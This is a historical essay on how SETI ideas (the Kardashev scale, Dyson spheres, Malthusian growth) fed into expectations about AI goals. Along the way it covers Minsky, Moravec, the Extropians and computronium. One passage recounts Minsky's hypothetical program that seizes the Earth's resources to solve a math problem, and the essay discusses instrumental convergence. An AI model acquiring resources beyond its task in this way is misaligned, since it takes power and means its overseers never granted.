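# How ideas of cosmic expansion from SETI and astrophysics shaped expectations about AI goals

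## What did Kardashev and Dyson propose, and what did they assume?

Many people who write about the future of artificial intelligence expect a powerful enough AI to spread through space, taking planets apart for material and surrounding stars to collect their light. Much of this picture comes from astronomers and physicists of the 1960s who were trying to work out what a very old alien civilization would look like through a telescope.

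In the early 1960s, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) was a new field that looked for radio signals or other traces of technology beyond the Earth. The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had helped start it in 1959 by proposing to listen for radio messages from nearby stars. Scientists had no aliens to study, so to decide what to look for, they had to guess what aliens would be doing, and their only model of a technological civilization was the one on Earth. Freeman Dyson, a British-born physicist in Princeton, published his guess in 1960, and Nikolai Kardashev, a radio astronomer in Moscow, published his in 1964. Both extrapolated the growth of human industry until it used the whole energy output of a star. They shared the expansionist assumption, which is that an advanced civilization or mind will keep increasing the energy, matter or space it uses.

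### Kardashev's transmitters

Kardashev presented his idea at a Soviet conference at the Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory in Armenia from 20 to 23 May 1964. *Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, the observatory's short account of the meeting, reports that the participants agreed that radio was the most practical means of contact with other civilizations. Kardashev's paper dealt with how much power a sender would need for conventional radio telescopes to pick up its message over astronomical distances. A transmitter that broadcasts in all directions spreads its power over an ever larger sphere, so a receiver ten times farther away collects only a hundredth as much.

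Kardashev sorted civilizations by how much power they could supply, a scheme astronomers now call the Kardashev scale. Ćirković (2016) quotes the original definitions in a review of the scale's first half-century. A Type I civilization has a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth" and uses about 4×10^12 watts. A Type II civilization can harness all the energy its star radiates, about 4×10^26 watts. A Type III civilization commands energy on the scale of its whole galaxy, about 4×10^37 watts. (Kardashev gave the figures in ergs per second; one watt is ten million ergs per second.) In this scheme, Types II and III broadcast, and civilizations like the human one listen. Kardashev called his estimates "unquestionably of no more than a tentative nature", and Ćirković, who admires the scale, stresses that Kardashev meant it as a practical guide for searches, not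 as a theory of what intelligence is like.

Most people who use the scale today are using a different one. As Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, complains, popular writers keep repeating that humanity has not yet reached Type I, although Kardashev set Type I at roughly the Earth of 1964. The change came from the American astronomer Carl Sagan. In 1973 Sagan wrote that each type stood above the last by a factor of about ten billion, and he proposed decimal steps in between. In Kardashev's own figures the gap between Types I and II is a factor of a hundred trillion, so equal steps required a new starting point. Sagan put Type I at 10^16 watts, 2,500 times Kardashev's value. Later writers turned his proposal into a formula, with P the power in watts:

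K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

Ćirković puts human power use in 2012 at about 1.77×10^13 watts, which gives a K of 0.72. Each increase of 0.1 in K requires ten times as much power. Kardashev's original Type I civilization has a K of only 0.66. The physicist Michio Kaku defines Type I as using all the sunlight that strikes a planet, which for the Earth puts the threshold at about 1.12.

Sagan's revision changed what the scale suggests about humanity. The 1964 scale put humanity roughly at Type I, listening for signals, while Sagan's version puts it partway up the scale, with another level above it.

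### The growth sum

Kardashev got from one type to the next by compound growth. In the 1964 paper he assumed that energy use rises by 1 percent a year. If g is the yearly growth rate, the time needed to go from power P1 to power P2 is

t = ln(P2 / P1) / ln(1 + g)

From 4×10^12 to 4×10^26 watts is a factor of 10^14, whose natural logarithm is 32.2. The natural logarithm of 1.01 is 0.00995. Dividing the one by the other gives about 3,240 years. Other growth rates give other dates:

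| Yearly growth | Years to the Sun's output | Years to the Galaxy's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | never |
| 1% | 3,240 | 5,790 |
| 2% | 1,630 | 2,910 |
| 4% | 820 | 1,470 |

The exact rate hardly matters. Even at a tenth of a percent a year the Sun's output is only some 32,000 years away, which is nothing beside the billions of years that many stars have had. This is why the sum impressed people: almost any positive number leads to the same place. But the rate has to stay positive, and the growth has to stay exponential, for thousands of years on end. Suppose instead that humanity had added the same amount of power every year after 1964, namely the 4×10^10 watts that 1 percent came to in that year. Reaching the Sun's output would then take 10^16 years, or roughly 700,000 times the present age of the universe. The whole result hangs on the shape of the curve, and the curve was an assumption.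 (Whether human energy use has kept to it is a matter for the records.)

The last column of the table also doesn't account for the speed of light. At 1 percent growth, a civilization would go from using the energy output of its own star to using that of the whole Galaxy in about 2,550 years. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so nothing could cross it in that time.

Kardashev addressed this difficulty in a chapter of Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), the English edition of a Russian book of 1969. He assumed that energy use would grow 4 percent a year, passing the Sun's output in 800 years and the Galaxy's in 1,500. He did the same calculation for matter and information, and found that after 2,000 years the civilization would be using the mass of more than ten million galaxies and storing more information than the universe has atoms. He concluded that exponential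 growth is a "transient phase". A civilization that expands at the speed of light reaches new matter in proportion to the surface of a growing sphere, so in the long run its intake can rise no faster than the square of the elapsed time. He estimated that the exponential phase would last about another thousand years.

He did not give up expansion itself, and his reasons are clearer in the chapter than in the 1964 paper. All the energy that people use ends up as heat. Kardashev reasoned that to avoid drastic changes of climate, artificial power on Earth must stay below about 1 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, and that at 4 percent growth humanity would reach that limit in 125 years. It could then hold its power output constant or move heavy industry into space. He rejected a constant output as "entirely unacceptable" because it would virtually mean an end to all further development.

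This is the step that carries the argument off the planet, and it is a judgement of value. Nothing in thermodynamics makes a constant power supply unacceptable. Kardashev himself allowed a few paragraphs later that a civilization whose knowledge grew by a fixed amount each year would still be viable. He had a reason for wanting more, though, which was his definition of a civilization. A highly developed civilization, as he defined it, is a stable state of matter that gathers and analyses information "for the purpose of extracting the maximum quantity of information" about its surroundings and itself, and for survival. Information needs mass and energy to carry it. So a civilization under this definition would stop developing only if it ran out of things to learn, which Kardashev thought most unlikely. (The reasoning resembles instrumental convergence, the later thesis that agents with very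 different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources.)

That comes close to putting the conclusion into the definition. A society that learned a good deal, decided it was enough and settled down would not qualify. The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner had listed loss of interest among the ways a civilization might end its development, along with degeneration and destruction. Kardashev replied that nobody had shown these fates to be unavoidable for every civilization. That is an adequate defence of searching, since a search needs only some civilizations to escape these fates. He also granted that if supercivilizations turned out not to exist, current ideas of unlimited growth would need complete revision.

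In the introduction to the same book, Kardashev's own editor, Kaplan, warned that an extrapolation holds for at most about as long as the period that supplied the data, and usually for much less. He noted that the same technique predicted an infinite human population around 2020 to 2030 and an infinite volume of scientific information around 1980, and he had no doubt that neither would happen. By Kaplan's rule, two centuries of industrial growth would support a forecast of at most two centuries, over which growth of 1 percent a year amounts to a factor of about seven.

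### Dyson's dark stars

Kardashev's definition of Type II gave the example of a civilization that had built a "Dyson sphere". Wright (2020), an astronomer who has written much of the recent literature on the subject, believes this was the first use of the term in print. The idea had appeared four years earlier in a one-page report in *Science*.

Dyson was interested in aliens who do not want to talk. Radio searches depend on somebody sending a signal, so he proposed looking instead for waste heat, which any user of energy must give off. Used energy degrades into heat, and in space that heat can escape only as low-temperature radiation. In *Detecting aliens through artificial sources of infra-red*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1998, he explained the point with the Earth at night. An infrared telescope a couple of thousand miles up would pick out the flares of the Kuwaiti oil fields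 first and then the big cities.

A civilization would have to give off heat on the scale of a star to be visible from another star, so Dyson needed a reason to think that any civilization used that much energy. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), he argued that industrial development is very quick compared with the life of a star, so any civilization astronomers observe will almost certainly be millions of years old and far ahead of our own. He then took as a "reasonable working hypothesis" that such beings will have expanded "to the limits set by Malthusian principles". Thomas Malthus was an English economist who held that a population tends to grow until it reaches the limits of its means of support.

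Dyson estimated those limits using the solar system as his model, because he had no data on other planetary systems. He put human energy use, "generously", at 10^13 watts. The most that might ever become available was the Sun's whole output, 4×10^26 watts, and, for building material, the mass of Jupiter, 2×10^30 grams. He knew that expansion to these limits sounded absurd and offered three calculations to show that it was not. Population and industry growing at 1 percent a year would expand by a factor of a trillion in about 3,000 years (more precisely, 2,780). Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would require about as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, would come to 200 grams per square centimetre, a layer two to three metres thick. Dyson thought this was enough to live on and to hold the machinery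 for collecting sunlight.

A civilization in such a place would hide its star. An astronomer would see a dark object about the size of the Earth's orbit, at a temperature of 200 to 300 kelvin (about -73 to 27°C), radiating as much energy as the star inside it. The radiation would be strongest in the infrared, near 10 microns. The Earth's atmosphere is transparent between 8 and 12 microns, so astronomers could start looking with existing telescopes on the ground.

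Dyson's calculations show that an intelligent species could have enough matter, energy and time for such a project, but not that it would want to undertake it. He first writes, "I only say that this is what may have happened in other systems." After the calculations, on the same page, he writes that Malthusian pressures "will ultimately drive" an intelligent species to exploit its resources in some such way. He adds that within a few thousand years of industrialising, barring accidents, "any intelligent species should be found occupying an artificial biosphere" around its star. He gives no new evidence about motives to justify moving from a possibility to an expectation. The stronger claim rests only on the Malthusian premise that no species will limit its own numbers or appetites before physical limits force it to.

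Dyson's paper argues from physics that anyone who uses the output of a star must give off waste heat, whatever their purpose. This doesn't depend on the paper's other claim, that someone will use a star's output, which follows from Malthusian reasoning, if it follows at all. Wright reports that Dyson, replying to readers in *Science* the same year, described the infrared signal as independent of how or why anyone had built the structure.

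### Corrections, and a debt to a novel

Most of the letters came from readers who had pictured a solid ball around a star and objected that it would break. Dyson agreed that a rigid shell was "mechanically impossible" and said that he had in mind a "loose collection or swarm of objects", each on its own orbit. According to David Darling's online encyclopedia, Dyson's reply described over 100,000 objects in a layer about a million kilometres thick. A solid shell would also drift into its star after the slightest push because, as Wright shows, a star exerts no net pull on a complete sphere around it. Astronomers now generally use "Dyson sphere" to mean any large swarm of artificial objects that captures much of a star's light.

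Dyson spent decades blaming the misunderstanding on his word "biosphere", which people heard as "ball". At 93, he was asked in Glass Bead's *The Way of the Pacific* whether he had ever described a ball enclosing the Sun, and he answered "No, never." But his 1960 report describes Jupiter's mass "distributed in a spherical shell revolving around the sun" and says the shell is to be "comfortably habitable". He gave Morris a fairer account in *Maker of Patterns*, an interview from the following year or so. He said that he had speculated about how one might build a shell, that the figures were order-of-magnitude estimates, and that journalists and novelists took them for descriptions of real objects.

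Dyson told Glass Bead that if the object should be named after anyone, it should be Olaf Stapledon, the British philosopher and novelist. In Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), stars without natural planets come to be "surrounded by concentric rings of artificial worlds". Dyson told Ghodsee, in *In Memoriam*, that the image of whole galaxies dimmed by inhabited structures had stayed with him. Darling suggests that Stapledon may have borrowed from the physicist J. D. Bernal, who also influenced Dyson directly. Twenty-three years after *Star Maker*, Dyson worked out a growth rate and a mass budget to test whether the fictional idea of a civilization surrounding its star was physically possible.

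### From "any species" to one in a million

Dyson's confidence about motives did not last. In a letter of April 1964, reprinted in Scientific American's *50 Years Ago*, he conceded that the proposed searches would detect technology, not intelligence. He wrote that "we have no idea" whether a truly intelligent society would keep an interest in advanced technology, or a need for it, over millions of years. This doubt is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim about "any intelligent species".

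Two years later, Dyson set aside the question of motives. In an essay for a volume in honour of the physicist Hans Bethe, he worked out how one might take a planet apart. As he retold it in Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, his method was to drive the planet like an electric motor, spinning it faster until the equator flies off. He called such schemes an existence proof, because if crude methods would work, the project is possible and better methods can only help. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, quotes him as saying "I do not need to discuss questions of motivation". Dyson observed that humans explode hydrogen bombs and send rockets to the Moon, though it is difficult to say exactly why. His rule was that if something is physically possible, however big or crazy, one technological society in a million might feel driven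 to do it.

Dyson's one-in-a-million premise of 1966 is very different from the premise of the 1960 paper, and it suits his purpose better. An astronomer who can survey a great many stars needs only one extravagant civilization, not typical ones, provided that there are enough civilizations for one to be extravagant and that its heat is bright enough to see. But the same premise is nearly useless for predicting what a particular civilization will do. Taken at face value, it puts the odds at a million to one against that civilization being extravagant. Anyone who treats enclosing a star as the normal destiny of intelligence is relying on the Malthusian claim of 1960, which the more careful argument of 1966 does not support.

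Wright, however, who follows Dyson's policy of saying as little as possible about purposes, notes that nobody need ever decide to build a Dyson sphere. As a species spreads through its planetary system, its structures could block more and more of the starlight, much as a growing forest eventually closes its canopy without any plan to do so. If so, expansion could happen without anyone holding it as a goal. The growth would still have to continue without anyone stopping it, and humanity is a long way from a Dyson sphere. Wright estimates that humanity has about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels in Earth orbit, enough to block roughly one part in 10^19 of the Sun's light.

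By 1998 Dyson was stating the premise as a condition. In a Web of Stories interview about infrared sources, he said astronomers might find extraterrestrials "who are expansionist or have not controlled their populations". Twenty years later he called the Dyson sphere a joke in an interview with the magazine *52 Insights*, which Farber (2018) forwarded to a mailing list under the title *Time to Speak About the Gods??*. He meant the "big round ball" that people had made out of his biosphere, and he insisted in the same answer that the search for infrared radiation had been a serious proposal. Without that context, the remark is easy to quote as a disavowal of everything.

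He had not turned against expansion either. He told Glass Bead that he found the current universe rather boring, with every planet but one dead, and he agreed that humans have a responsibility to transform it. He hoped that life would spread, but he did not think this was inevitable.

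## How did these ideas reach people writing about machine intelligence?

Two founders of artificial intelligence associated with the astronomers who were looking for aliens, and in the 1990s a mailing list brought together several people who later shaped the debate about AI risk. Some of the links from Kardashev and Dyson to the idea of an AI that takes planets apart are real, but neither personal contact nor similar ideas prove that one person borrowed from another. This section therefore grades each link as documented influence if a writer on machines cites the astronomers or builds on their designs, as shared company if the people only met or wrote in the same place, and as resemblance if only the ideas match.

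### Minsky and McCarthy among the astronomers

In July 1970, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, drafted a talk called *Artificial Intelligence and Interstellar Communication*. He explains that he was asked to speak about interstellar communication as an "expert" on AI, so he looks for connections between the two subjects. He suggests that AI research may help people imagine more of the forms intelligence could take in the universe, and that humans who make contact with aliens might find themselves talking to an artificial intelligence.

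Neither connection concerns how much energy a machine would use or what goals it would have. McCarthy also promised closing remarks on interstellar travel, which he described as independent of his work on AI, but the draft breaks off during its survey of AI research, before it reaches them. The plan still shows that McCarthy had to search for a link between the two fields in 1970. The draft documents contact with SETI, but no influence from Kardashev or Dyson.

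Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a more direct link. In September 1971 the American and Soviet academies of sciences held a joint meeting at Byurakan, the Armenian observatory where Kardashev had spoken seven years before. *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2023) calls it the first international conference on the subject. Kardashev, Dyson and Sagan all attended, according to Gindilis and Gurvits (2019), in *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space*. Poulain (2017), in *The soviet-era conference on communicating with aliens*, reports that Minsky was there too and launched a water-powered toy rocket in the observatory garden. The proceedings also mention the rocket, and Minsky recalled the launch to Dyson's son George in 1994.

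Minsky's own remarks in the sessions would matter more, but neither history reports them. The place to look for them is the 428-page proceedings, *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1973), edited by Sagan. Until somebody finds a passage in which Minsky applies Kardashev's or Dyson's reasoning to machines, Byurakan shows only that he attended the same meeting as people who discussed these ideas. Even a complete transcript would miss some of the informal conversations. *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* credits a small group, including Sagan and Kardashev, with changing the field's name from "communication with" to "search for" extraterrestrial intelligence while drinking a good deal of Armenian cognac.

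In 1982 Minsky signed *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Sagan, 1982), a petition in *Science* calling for a worldwide radio search. He was the only AI researcher among the 68 co-signatories, who also included Dyson and Kardashev. Some writers had argued that there are no aliens, because nobody has rebuilt the Galaxy or settled the solar system. The petition replies that this argument rests on "a major extrapolation from the circumstances on Earth, here and now", a phrase that also fairly describes Dyson's and Kardashev's own work in the 1960s. It adds that its signatories disagree about such arguments, so a signature shows that a person supported the search, but not whether they believed in cosmic expansion.

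Minsky set out his own views in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), an essay for a book about extraterrestrials. It argues that humans could talk to aliens because both would think in similar ways. Minsky reasons that all problem-solvers face limits on space, time and materials, so a mind needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to manage its resources.

Minsky supported this with an experiment he had run with his student Daniel Bobrow. They worked through the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines, which are abstract computers defined by short lists of rules. Most of them stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted. Minsky concluded that any mind that evolves by trying simple processes first will discover arithmetic, and he suspected that the same holds for ideas about objects, causes and goals.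 His list of what intelligent aliens should share with humans includes breaking problems into subgoals, allocating scarce resources efficiently, and enough self-awareness "to provide for the problem-solver's own welfare".

Minsky's argument contains most of what the later literature on AI calls instrumental convergence. But his aliens allocate scarce resources well, which is different from gathering as many as possible, and a mind that allocates well may have less need to gather more. He also restricts the argument to "relatively early stages" of mental evolution, in which beings still care about survival and "expansion of control over the physical world". He thought humans might be unable to sympathise with what such beings care about later, and he called his own arguments "very weak".

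SETI was the occasion for Minsky's essay, but its content came from computer science, especially the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that reached its goals by replacing hard problems with easier ones. Minsky does not mention Kardashev or Dyson. Both McCarthy's draft and Minsky's essay apply ideas from AI to SETI, whereas one would expect the reverse if astronomers had taught AI researchers to think about expansion. Minsky also had reasons besides SETI to know Dyson's work. His recorded memoirs at Web of Stories include an episode called "Freeman Dyson proves what I couldn't".

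Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook credits Minsky with an early example of a resource-hungry machine: a program set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, that takes over the Earth's resources to build itself more computers. That example is limited to the Earth, but two decades after the alien essay, Minsky predicted that people would upload their minds into machines, and that these small, robust descendants might be able to colonise the Galaxy. He was speaking at a workshop at NASA's Ames Research Center, reported in *Future of Intelligence in the Cosmos* (Langhoff, Pilcher and colleagues, 2007). If humans are the only intelligent species, he added, this may be necessary "to keep the universe meaningful". Earlier in the same session, the physicist Paul Davies had presented the Kardashev scale alongside the technological singularity, the hypothetical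 point at which smarter-than-human machines speed up progress beyond human ability to keep pace. The two sets of ideas were therefore being presented together by 2007, but the workshop took place too late to explain how they were first connected.

### Moravec's expanding machines

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, described machines spreading across the universe in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He dated the first version July 1976 and revised it in 1978. He expected computers to match human thought within about ten years, after which they could work on their own design as programmers and engineers. He also thought they would be much better suited to space than people, because a human colony needs pressure, gravity and decoration, while a machine can be built "to live in free space and love it".

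Moravec then argues from growth rates, writing that societies compete and "those that can sustain the most rapid expansion dominate sooner or later". As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a human colony and a machine colony start out the same size, and that the human colony doubles every twenty years and the machine colony every five. After a century the human colony has grown 32-fold and the machine colony about a million-fold, so machines make up more than 99.99 percent of the total without anyone having to decide that they should take over. Moravec ends with a single merged mind spreading out from the solar system and "converting non-life into mind", perhaps until it meets other minds expanding toward it.

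Moravec's picture is very close to Dyson's and Kardashev's, but his argument is different. Dyson's 1960 argument required every species to grow until it hit physical limits. Moravec needs only some communities to outgrow the rest, because these will eventually make up most of the total as long as anyone can grow and no one can stop the fastest. The economist Robin Hanson later applied similar reasoning to the absence of visible alien civilizations. Moravec's references cover octopuses, whales, birds and microchips, but include nothing by Kardashev, Dyson or Sagan. He does mention the space habitats of Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, and in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) he recommends robot factories on the Moon or the asteroids as a "fast growing and lucrative investment". This language is typical of the space-settlement movement rather than radio astronomy.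 These two texts establish only a resemblance between Moravec's ideas and the earlier ones. Dyson also worked in Princeton, so an idea of his could have reached Moravec through O'Neill, but that is a guess.

Moravec's view hardly changed. In a 1992 speech quoted in Elon University's collection of old internet predictions, he said that robots "will expand and transform what they occupy" until the inhabited part of the universe becomes a cyberspace.

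One writer on machines in those years, Robert Freitas, did cite the astronomers. In his 1980 paper *Interstellar Probes*, he adopted Kardashev's classification, called it "particularly useful", and gave a Dyson sphere of orbiting habitats as an example of a Type II culture. Freitas later wrote about self-replicating machines and nanotechnology, subjects that many transhumanists of the 1990s followed closely. This is documented influence, although Freitas was writing about how to find aliens and took from Kardashev a way of classifying them.

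### The Extropian list

The Extropians, a transhumanist group formed in California around 1990, wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. Max More's statement of their principles in the early 1990s listed "boundless expansion" first. Subscribers to their email list included Hanson, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Robert Bradbury, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who soon became one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of AI.

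On 10 June, in a post titled *Fractal Tardis Brains*, Yudkowsky (1999) reacted to a physics news story with "So much for the black-hole limits on Jupiter Brains." A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical computer the size of a large planet, a term he evidently saw no need to explain to the list. He imagined each posthuman as a Jupiter brain, civilization as a brain made of those, and the Galaxy as a brain made of civilizations. He also recalled a discussion of the limits of physics in a "Singularity Colloquium" the year before, and said he doubted there was any ceiling. On 28 December, in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, Hanson (1999) announced a paper by Sandberg on "Daily Life Among the Jupiter Brains". In contrast to Yudkowsky, Sandberg set out how physics limits the density, speed, size, heat loss and internal communication of very large computers.

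So the members of this circle were discussing planet-sized computers together before any of them had an institute. The posts do not show where they got the idea. Neither mentions Dyson or Kardashev; Yudkowsky instead names the science fiction writers David Zindell and Greg Egan. Both posts discuss what such a brain could do, but not why it would want to be so big.

Bradbury's Matrioshka brain clearly draws on Dyson, since it is a computer made of nested Dyson spheres. This is the firmest link between the SETI literature and the list. Bradbury borrowed an engineering design, which he could do without accepting the Malthusian premise that first led Dyson to it.

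The circle gained an institute in 2000, when Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, and another in 2005, when Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Sandberg became a researcher there and Hanson an associate. Ćirković, the astronomer who wrote the admiring review of Kardashev's scale, edited the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, and Yudkowsky wrote its chapter on AI. So by 2008 at the latest, a specialist on Kardashev was working directly with the people who were developing the argument about AI. Ćirković also gave the Oxford institute as one of his two affiliations in 2016, but that is late evidence, since Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* two years earlier. These ties are closer than a week together at Byurakan, but they still show only that the people involved worked together.

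Some apparent connections between SETI and writing about AI are weak. *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), quotes an essay prompt that names Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees and the physicist Stephen Hawking in connection with the dangers of AI. Rees and Hawking had also signed Sagan's petition 33 years earlier. This overlap could easily be a coincidence, because famous scientists sign many things over three decades and both men were at Cambridge.

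### Roots that need no aliens

The argument that a powerful AI would gather resources can also be traced to work outside astronomy. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design an even better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Moravec's self-improving machines follow the same logic.

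Good argued that a machine would get smarter, but not that it would get bigger, and people who accepted his argument did not always expect it to grow. Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* foresaw "ultra-intelligent machines" working in partnership with the best human minds. It also reported the computing pioneer John Kemeny's view that computers would be a new form of life living in symbiosis with people, who would supply them with electricity and spare parts and help them reproduce.

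In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. It needs a constructor that follows a coded description, and a copier that duplicates the description so that the offspring has one too. If every machine makes one copy per generation and none break down, one machine becomes 2^n after n generations, or about a billion after thirty. The idea that machines might reproduce was older, and *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* finds it in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* By 1980 people writing about aliens had turned von Neumann's theory into the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself from local materials and sends the copies on. An AI writer who mentions such a probe may have taken the idea from von Neumann directly or from the SETI authors who applied his theory to spacecraft.

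A motive can come from economics. In the 1940s von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet a few conditions of consistency acts as if they were maximising expected utility. Such an agent picks the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

where p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that action, and u(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. The theorem puts no restriction on what the agent values. To get from here to an AI that wants resources, one has to add that more resources would raise the expected utility of most such agents. That is a further claim, and a disputable one, but it is a claim about goals and means. It would be just as true or false if nobody had ever thought about aliens.

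Together, these sources account for a machine that improves itself, multiplies and has a reason to seek more resources, but they don't cover how much it could acquire. Kardashev and Dyson gave later writers a sense of that scale by treating the Sun's output as energy a civilization could use, and Dyson also showed by calculation that using it breaks no law of physics. SETI may have contributed this sense of scale to the argument about AI, while the motive came from elsewhere.

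Shared sources could also explain some of the likeness. Ćirković's *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context* names Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Olaf Stapledon and J. B. S. Haldane as Dyson's imaginative precursors, all of whom wrote about the far future well before SETI began. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* mentions J. D. Bernal, who also influenced Dyson, for his image of self-maintaining machines that keep humans alive. If Moravec's machines and Dyson's sphere both derive from the British speculation of the 1920s and 1930s, they would look alike even if neither man had read the other.

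A similarity between two ideas is weak evidence of influence without documents linking them. In his 1964 letter, quoted in Palladium's *Greening the Heavens*, Dyson wrote that intelligence might be a benign influence that produces scattered groups of philosopher-kings, or that it might be "a cancer". The word resembles later fears of runaway AI, but Dyson was writing about living species, and Minsky's essay, Moravec's two papers and the 1999 list posts do not refer to the letter.

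### What the archives would have to show

Most of the evidence that could settle these questions probably exists, in the Byurakan proceedings and in the papers of people who attended or helped arrange such meetings. For example, in July 1971 Sagan wrote from Cornell University to Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, enclosing a list of participants and a provisional agenda naming who would open each discussion. Lederberg was helping to build DENDRAL, an AI program that worked out the structure of molecules, and he later chaired the *Workshop on Cultural Evolution* (1975), part of a series on interstellar communication. If anyone carried ideas between the two fields in those years, he is as good a candidate as Minsky. To establish influence, a historian would need to find one of these people using Kardashev's growth curve or Dyson's Malthusian premise when discussing what machines will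 do.

To learn which idea came first in the 1990s, one could search the dated list archive for the earliest posts saying that an AI would seek resources, and check the reasons their writers give. Astronomy is a premise if the writer starts from Dyson spheres or the absence of any sign of aliens, concludes that advanced minds expand, and then applies this to AI. It is only an example if the writer starts from an agent with a goal, works out that resources would help, and then mentions stars as one such resource, because the argument would hold without them. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's drafts and letters from before 2003 or so would be better evidence than their published papers, since authors often add references to respectable earlier work late in the writing.

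The rival account needs the same standard of evidence. A later paper's citation of Good or von Neumann does not show that its author got the idea from them, just as Minsky's signature on a petition does not show that he got it from Sagan. A search for citations will always miss some influences, because by the 1990s Dyson's sphere had been in science fiction for decades. A member of the Extropian list could have learned of it from a novel without having heard of Dyson's paper in *Science*.

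## How did a habitat around a star become a computer?

The sphere Dyson proposed in 1960 was a place to live, so it had to stay at a temperature that living things can bear, and its size depended on how many inhabitants it had to support. In 1966 Dyson widened the idea to cover any activity that uses a star's worth of energy. Many later authors have imagined the sphere as a tool for computation, according to *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on a SETI meeting.

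A computer can run at any temperature its materials survive, and there is no obvious point at which it is big enough. Dyson used a Malthusian argument to explain why a species would want all of its star's energy. Once the sphere is a computer, the question becomes how many calculations a star can power, which physicists can work out. It is then easy to overlook that the Malthusian argument is gone and that no other reason for wanting all that energy has replaced it.

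### Computronium

Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to compute as much as physics allows. The idea came from the physics of computation. In the 1980s Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were building machines to run cellular automata, grids of cells that each change state by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. Boston University's *Toffoli vita* (2021) describes one of these machines, CAM-8, developed between 1987 and 1993, as embodying "the concept of programmable matter". Chen, reporting for the American Physical Society, dates that phrase to 1991 and credits it to both men. Science News used the word "computronium" in the title of a February 1990 feature, *Computronium*, though people often date the word to 1991 as well.

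Margolus had a physical reason to expect such a material. In physics, things interact only with their neighbours, and the microscopic laws work in reverse, so a system's present state contains enough information to recover its past. In *Crystalline Computation*, he argued that hardware built on these two principles could do more logic in less space and time, and with less wasted energy, than any other kind. He expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystal-like arrays of identical elements. He wrote in 1998 that a "small chunk" of this computronium would outdo all the computers then in the world combined. His prediction was about how good hardware could get, and it didn't depend on converting planets into computers.

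The word "computronium" reached the Extropians directly from Margolus, with no astronomer in between. Their mailing list documents this influence. When a subscriber asked Eugene Leitl whether he had coined the word, Leitl (1998) replied by quoting the passage about the small chunk. However, the members soon lost track of the word's origin. Bradbury (2002), in *Computronium*, told the list that Robert Freitas seemed to have invented it in May 1999, six months after Leitl's reply.

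Bradbury's message also preserves two definitions of computronium then in use. Leitl defines it as any matter that supports computation, especially artificial substances that do so efficiently. Yudkowsky defines it as matter transformed "from its natural state" into a maximally efficient computer, and jokes that a true Extropian would say computronium is matter's natural state. The joke treats every ordinary rock as a computer that nobody has built yet, which is a value judgement rather than a finding of physics.

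### How big can a computer get?

Sandberg's 1999 paper on planet-sized Jupiter brains followed Dyson's later policy of setting aside the question of motives. Sandberg argued that physics constrains all intelligent beings, so one can work out some of what they can and cannot do without knowing what they want. He quantified several of these constraints in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*

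The first constraint is signal delay. Light takes 2R/c to cross a ball of radius R, where c is the speed of light. If all its parts have to keep in step, a computer of that size cannot complete a cycle in less time. A machine running at a billion cycles a second can therefore have a radius of at most 15 centimetres. One with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, a little smaller than the Earth, is limited to 25 cycles a second.

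Heat is a problem because a solid ball produces it throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If every cubic metre gives off P watts and the surface can reach a temperature T, the largest possible radius is

R = 3σT⁴ / P

where σ, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, is 5.67×10^-8 in standard units. Sandberg took 3,600 kelvin as the temperature above which molecular matter melts. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, his round figure for current processors, the ball can be no more than 29 centimetres in radius. If it ran as cool as a human brain, it could reach 2 kilometres.

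A designer can get around this by running the machine more slowly. In the kind of circuit Sandberg considered, running at about 3 percent of full speed cuts the heat to a thousandth, so the radius can grow a thousandfold, from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. By his scaling, the larger machine does about thirty million times as many operations per second as the smaller one, despite its slower speed. Pumping coolant through the ball also helps, but the pipes take up room that could be used for computing.

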